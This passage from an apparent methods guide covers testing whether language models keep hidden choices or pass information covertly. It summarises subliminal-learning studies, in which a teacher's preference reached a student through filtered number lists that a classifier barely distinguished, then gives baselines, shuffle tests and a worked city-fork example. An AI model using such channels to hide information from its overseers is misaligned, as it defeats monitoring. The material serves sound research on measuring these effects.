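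If the receiver beats the guesser, the text contains information about the secret, but the sender may not have hidden it there on purpose. A sender whose secret is "Japan" may mention temples without meaning to give anything away. If the receiver fails, the text may still contain information that another reader could use.

### Subliminal learning

Information can pass between models through text that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

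Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reply that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal.

A student that says "panda" may simply be a model that likes pandas, so the experiment needs several comparisons:

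| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The model before fine-tuning | It already favoured the animal |
| A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no assigned favourite | Training on numbers changes its favourites |
| A student trained on numbers from a teacher that loves another animal | Numbers from any animal-loving teacher have the same effect |

The student in the second row corresponds to the guesser who never saw the message. It is trained the same way on the same kind of data, but its teacher had no assigned favourite to pass on. Van der Weijden and colleagues included the first two comparisons but not the third, which Cloud and colleagues used.

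The largest effects are unlikely to be coincidence. When the researchers used politicians instead of animals, a Qwen2.5-7B student trained by an ordinary teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher favoured Trump did so in about 78%. If someone picked one of these two students at random, a single answer would provide about 0.58 of a possible 1 bit of information about which one it was.

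The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the number sequences of a panda-loving teacher from those of an ordinary one, but it did little better than chance. Given one sequence of each kind, it would identify which was which about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both teachers favoured the same numbers, such as 123 and 678. A more powerful classifier might have done better. The student also had 10,000 examples to learn from, so even a very slight difference in each could add up.

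The effect was inconsistent across animals and models. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the ordinary student did. A Ministral model showed almost no effect for any preference. Qwen students whose teachers had an animal preference gave a clear one-word answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary students, so the training had disrupted more than their choice of animal.

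Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, and its "rank" sets how many. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but fell to 1.0% at rank 2. Since training on numbers can push a preference well below its starting point, the model before fine-tuning is not a sufficient control. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

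The result also depended on the context. The rank-32 student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when it had the same opening instructions as during training, but only 12.9% of the time without them. A test that changes those instructions could therefore miss a preference the student had acquired.

Repeating the training on the same data is a weak check. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, the five training runs for each preference all used the same 10,000 examples. The agreement between those runs is therefore weak evidence that another set of numbers from the same teacher would have worked.

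Other researchers have found the effect in different kinds of text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to students in eight new tasks. Each task had control students trained on data from a neutrally instructed teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text and found strong transmission for two of five preferences, weak effects for two and no significant effect for one. But paraphrases are harder to filter than numbers, and the researchers could not rule out slight differences in meaning between the two teachers' versions.

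In all of these experiments, the student received the information through training that changed its weights. Two chatbots normally keep the same weights while they exchange messages, so subliminal learning is not evidence that they could signal to each other in this way. The researchers told the teachers to love an animal, which changed the numbers they wrote, but did not ask them to send a message.

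## How to build the comparison

Tests of memory, secrets and hidden messages can all follow the same procedure. The observer writes down the claim and what will count as a match, finds out how often matches occur without the supposed link, and then runs the test. The order matters because someone who has already seen "Tokyo" twice can easily think of a reason to count it as a match.

### State the claim and its rivals

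A testable claim about a model's memory specifies the information, where the model is supposed to keep it, and the two moments that information connects. For example, instead of claiming that "the model remembers its city," which is too vague to test, an observer might claim that when a model says it has a city in mind, it keeps something outside the visible conversation that affects which city it later names.

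Matching choices could also come from text in the conversation, a memory feature or the model's habits. A good comparison keeps all three and removes only the supposed cause, which here is the reasoning trace. The observer can give fresh copies of the model the same visible messages and account settings but no trace. If those copies agree with each other as often as copies that have the trace, the other three factors are enough to explain the matches.

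Before running any trials, the observer should also set the number of trials and the scoring rule, including whether "New York" matches "New York City" and how to count a refusal. Someone who keeps adding trials until the matches look impressive will get such a result by luck far more often than the p-value indicates.

### Who should choose the secret

If the claim is about storing or passing on information, a random number generator should choose the secret. Guessing its most common answers then gives a model no advantage on average, as with the four-digit strings and canaries described earlier. The software should draw a new secret for every trial, because many guesses at one secret would bring back the stacking effect. A person should not pick the secrets, since people's choices are predictable too.

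A random secret can't show whether a model makes a silent choice of its own, because the generator has already made the choice. In Shkolnikov's experiment, models kept to an option almost perfectly when the text named it, but gave scattered answers when they were only told to choose one.

| Claim | Who should choose |
|---|---|
| A memory feature carries facts into new conversations | The generator |
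| One model can pass a hidden message to another | The generator |
| A model settles on a city when it says it has one | The model |
| Two copies can coordinate without contact | The models |

### A baseline for the model's own choices

When the model has to choose, the observer also needs its answers from fresh conversations without the supposed memory or contact. These conversations need to use the same model version, wording, settings and preceding text as the test.

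The preceding text is easy to overlook. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) sought to correct for models' tendency to give certain scores whatever text they are judging. They measured which numbers each model produced most often by asking it for random ones, both on their own and after the scoring instructions. They then adjusted the model's scores to allow for this bias.

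In a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.619 without correction. It rose to 0.650 when Asato and colleagues corrected for habits measured without the task instructions, and to 0.715 when they included the instructions. Nearly all of the further gain came from Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 0.142 to 0.470, while the other four models changed by less than 0.01. The effect of preceding text can therefore vary widely between models, so it is safest to include that text when measuring habits.

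A local copy of a model may also be a poor substitute for the one a company serves. Parikh tested a Nemotron model locally, with its weights stored at reduced precision, and through an online service. The two versions had the same top answer in only 58 of 96 categories.

### Settings that services ignore, and models that change

In the census, 47 of the 105 routes ignored a request for a temperature of 0. Parikh divided the number of different answers in four tries by four and counted a route as complying if the result fell by at least 0.05.

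That rule can miss compliance by a model whose answers already varied little. Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 1.2 different answers in eight tries at a requested temperature of 1, so its score over four tries could fall by only about 0.05 even if the temperature dropped to zero. Some of the 47 routes may therefore have complied without a detectable change. An observer can collect the baseline through the same service and with the same request as the test, to avoid relying on the requested temperature.

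The models' pooled answers were stable over time. Parikh compared 41 models' answers to 31 prompts in July 2026 with answers to the same prompts in September and early October, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no answers in common. The average divergence was 0.031 bits, hardly more than the 0.028 bits between two random halves of the same runs.

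But this pooled average can hide changes in a single model. The observer should collect half the baseline before the test and half after it, then check whether the two halves differ more than halves chosen at random would. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses the same kind of two-sample comparison to check whether a service is running the model it is supposed to run.

### Reading probabilities or counting answers

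If a developer has published a model's weights, the observer can calculate the probability of each answer directly, as Ansari did for numbers. This works well when the possible answers are short and easy to list, and the model answers without reasoning first. For numbers from 1 to 100, it takes at most 200 short calculations per prompt. Sampling is the practical choice for commercial models, long answers and models that reason before they answer.

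Both methods should measure how often replies are unusable. In one of Ansari's conditions, Qwen3-0.6B had only a 15% chance of replying with a bare number in the right range. The probabilities of the numbers still describe those replies, but not the other 85%. Ansari excluded models from the main comparisons if this chance was below 10%.

Sampling also makes choices look more uneven than they are. If a generator draws 100 numbers uniformly at random from 1 to 100, about 37 of the possible numbers will not appear and others will appear several times. The counts will then have a total variation distance of about 0.37 from a uniform distribution, although the generator's true distance is zero. An observer should compare a model's distance with the distance for a uniform random generator that makes the same number of draws.

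### How many answers to collect

With a baseline of 100 answers, the favourite's estimated share will usually be within 10 percentage points of its true value, and with 400 answers it will usually be within 5. If the baseline is small, the observer should repeat the final calculation with a match probability near the top of the plausible range.

The number of test pairs needed depends mainly on how predictable the answers are. This table shows how many matches in a row an observer needs to favour perfect memory over chance by at least 1,000 to 1, if every pair has an independent first answer.

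| Chance of a match without memory | Matches needed |
|---|---|
| 90.25% (a model that says "oak" 95% of the time) | 68 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 27.4% | 6 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.01% (a random four-digit string) | 1 |

If memory sometimes fails, the test needs more pairs. The observer can estimate how many by simulating the test with an imperfect memory and with no memory, and seeing how often the results overlap.

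### Answers missing from the baseline

Suppose both copies name Reykjavik, which never appeared among 200 baseline answers. By the 3/N rule given earlier, its probability could be as high as 1.5%, which supports a likelihood ratio of about 67 to 1.

Adding one to every count, as Parikh does, gives a less cautious figure. If the baseline contained 15 different cities, Reykjavik would be the sixteenth, and its estimated probability would be 1/216, giving a ratio of 216 to 1. Asato and colleagues replace very small probabilities with 10⁻¹². This is reasonable for probabilities read directly from a model, but in a test based on 200 samples, a single match would count as evidence of a trillion to 1.

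A rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next answer is new as the share of baseline answers that appeared exactly once. If ten of the 200 baseline answers are cities that appeared only once, about 5% of later answers should be cities missing from the baseline, so a few new cities in the test are normal.

### Shuffled pairings

The observer can also build a comparison from the test results. If two models answer in pairs, shuffling one model's answers across the pairs preserves how often each model gives each answer but breaks any link between the partners' answers.

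Suppose that in three trials model A outputs Tokyo, Paris and Tokyo, while model B outputs Tokyo, Paris and Lisbon. They match twice. There are six ways to order B's answers, and two of them give two matches, so the p-value is 1/3 and the matches are weak evidence of a link.

With more trials, software can shuffle the answers thousands of times. If b of B shuffles produce at least as many matches as the real pairs, the p-value is

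p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can never be zero.

Shuffling can create false evidence of a link if it also removes something that partners share for an unrelated reason. Suppose two unconnected models always answer "oak" to 20 questions about trees and "apple" to 20 questions about fruit, so all 40 of their answers match. Shuffling all the answers together would often pair "oak" with "apple" and reduce the matches to about 20, which would make the models look connected. Shuffling only within each question would keep all 40 matches and correctly show no evidence of a link.

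Schaeffer and colleagues found that a shared prompt also makes longer replies more alike. Shuffling across prompts would therefore make that ordinary resemblance look like evidence of a link.

If each pair reads a different text, such as its own email, there may be no other pairs with the same prompt to shuffle with. The observer then has to show each text to additional copies of the model that have no contact with either partner, and measure how often their choices match. If the service changes during the test, shuffling should also stay within a day or a model version, because partners share those too.

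### Count prompts and comparisons

If a test uses 20 prompts with ten pairs each, the observer should subtract each prompt's baseline match rate from its observed match rate, then average the 20 differences. A bootstrap over prompts, like Parikh's bootstrap over categories, shows how much the average depends on the choice of prompts. If the test uses only one prompt, repeating it can't show that the result holds for other prompts.

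Trying many tests also produces accidental successes. An observer who runs 20 independent tests with a 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict when there are many comparisons. The observer can also pick the most promising test from a first set of conversations and repeat only that test in new ones.

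### Check that the test can succeed

A positive control gives the model the information the test is supposed to detect. In the city test, the observer's software could write a randomly drawn city into the developer's instructions, then ask the usual question. If the model doesn't name the city, a lack of matches in the real test would be weak evidence that it had kept nothing.

Supplying the city in only one in five conversations would show whether the test can detect a weak link. The analysis also needs a control. Ansari ran numbers from two ordinary random number generators through the same code as the models' results. With 200,000 draws from each generator, the distances from an even spread were 0.004 and 0.009, so the code was not creating the unevenness in the models' results.

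### Ways to spread the choices out

An observer may want a model's answers to vary more, so that a match is stronger evidence. Asking for a random answer does little to help. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and 78% of the answers were 42. When they added "Do not pick 42" to the prompt, 52% of the answers were 37.

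Raising the temperature may not be enough either. In some of the researchers' tasks, the model's top score was 14 points above the next, which makes the top answer about 1.2 million times as probable as the second at a temperature of 1. A 70:30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows no more than 2.

Jang and colleagues also tried ten ways to make GPT-4o follow stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The eight methods that asked for one answer per call had average total variation distances of at least 0.43 from the target, even with step-by-step reasoning. The two that asked for the whole distribution at once reduced the distance to 0.03. Much of this improvement could come from copying, since the prompts stated the probabilities. But asking for the whole distribution also helped on 100 opinion survey questions, where the model had to estimate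 the probabilities itself. Its distance from people's real answers was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as one simulated person at a time.

Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the model gives several answers with a probability for each. They tested it on 40 questions such as "Name a US state". 100 answers from GPT-4.1 covered 9% of the valid options with one answer per call, 66% with lists of 20 answers and their probabilities, and 61% with lists without probabilities. Most of the gain therefore came from listing, which lets the model avoid answers it has already given. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers.

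Small models may not be able to follow the format for verbalized sampling. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the method reduced the error of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by at most 12%. With the published prompt, the model gave every answer a probability of zero for 46 of 100 targets.

A varied list doesn't prevent two conversations from matching, because both lists may start with Tokyo. The observer's software has to draw an answer from the list. The test then shows whether the model can keep a supplied secret, and no longer tests whether it made a silent choice.

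**Random strings.** Misaki and Akiba (*String Seed of Thought*, 2025) told models to write a random string and use it to choose an option. A model might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder. Misaki and Akiba prove that this makes the options close to equally likely if the characters are independent and not too predictable. With five options, if the distribution of each character's remainder is 0.25 from uniform in total variation distance, ten characters bring the distribution of choices to within 0.001 of uniform.

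In one test, models had to choose among nine numbers, with a 36% chance for "nine" and 8% for each of the others. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and those probabilities, in thousandths, averaged over sets of 100 answers. It is calculated with natural logarithms, so the maximum is 693, and a model that always answered "nine" would score 300.

| Source of the answers | Plain request | With a random string |
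|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 297 | 45 |
| o4-mini-high | 62 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 261 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138 | 18 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 14 | |

The random strings brought QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 close to the score of a real generator, which isn't zero because 100 draws never match the target exactly. On open-ended questions, the strings increased DeepSeek-R1's average from 4.7 to 6.2 distinct answers in eight replies to the same question, while raising its temperature to 1 gave 5.6. But Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail to carry out the calculation. A model that uses only the first character will also stay predictable if its strings usually start the same way.

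Using a random string to choose a city can create a new false match between forks. If the string is in the visible conversation, both forks can calculate the same city from it without having kept a choice. If the model writes the string in its reasoning trace, the forks may agree because both received the trace.

Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description of the simulated person. These changes reduced the distance between simulated and real survey answers from 0.46 to 0.36, while changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests for metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase. An observer who varies the wording needs a baseline for each version, because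 two copies of a model that receive the same version will favour the same answers.

### The city test from start to finish

This example uses invented counts. An observer wants to know whether a model keeps something outside the visible conversation that affects which city it later names. The service keeps reasoning traces between turns, and the memory feature is off. The observer tells the model to choose a city secretly and reply only "Ready", so the visible text is identical every time.

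For the baseline, the observer gives 200 fresh copies the visible messages without any earlier reasoning and asks each for its city.

| City | Answers |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | 90 |
| Kyoto | 40 |
| Paris | 30 |
| Lisbon | 20 |
| Prague | 10 |
| Ten other cities, once each | 10 |

The estimated chance that two of these copies match is

(90×89 + 40×39 + 30×29 + 20×19 + 10×9) / (200×199) = 27.4%,

with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. As a positive control, the observer's software writes a random city into the developer's instructions in 20 more conversations. The model names the right city every time, so it can reveal a secret when it has one.

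The observer then starts 40 new conversations, forks each one into two copies after "Ready", and asks both copies for the city. Both copies receive any reasoning that the model wrote before "Ready". Habit alone would produce about 11 matches on average, while a model that retrieved a stored city in half of the conversations would average about 25. The observer finds 22 matches.

The p-value is the chance of at least 22 matches from habit alone:

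Σ_{k=22}^{40} C(40, k) × 0.274^k × 0.726^(40−k) ≈ 0.0002.

If the true match probability were 32%, two standard deviations above the estimate, the p-value would still be only about 0.002.

The trace may have made the model more repetitive without recording a city. To check, the observer compares the first copy from each conversation with the second copies from the other 39. Of these 1,560 pairs, 422 (27%) match. The model is therefore about as repetitive overall as in the baseline, and the additional agreement appears only between copies of the same conversation.

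Before the test, the observer had also chosen two versions of the memory claim to compare with chance. In one, the model retrieves its city half the time. Each match then favours memory by 2.324 to 1, and each mismatch halves the odds:

2.324²² × 0.5¹⁸ ≈ 435.

The results favour this version over chance by about 435 to 1. In the other version, the model retrieves its city 90% of the time, so each match counts for 3.383 to 1 but each mismatch divides the odds by ten:

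3.383²² × 0.1¹⁸ ≈ 0.0000004.

The results are more than two million times as likely under chance agreement as under reliable memory. The small p-value is evidence against habit alone, but the 18 mismatches are stronger evidence against reliable memory. Correcting the observed 55% agreement rate for chance suggests that the model retrieved a city in about 38% of conversations, with a plausible range of about 15% to 60%.

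The observer had also planned to separate the conversations by whether the service's usage records showed any reasoning before "Ready". The model reasoned in 17 conversations, and the copies matched in 16 of them. In the other 23, they matched 6 times, the number expected from habit.

The observer can conclude that, with this model, prompt and service, hidden reasoning carried information that affected the later choice of city. Most likely, the model usually wrote down a city when it reasoned, but the observer can't read the trace to confirm this. The observer found no sign of another store in the 23 conversations without reasoning, but that is too few to rule out a weak one.
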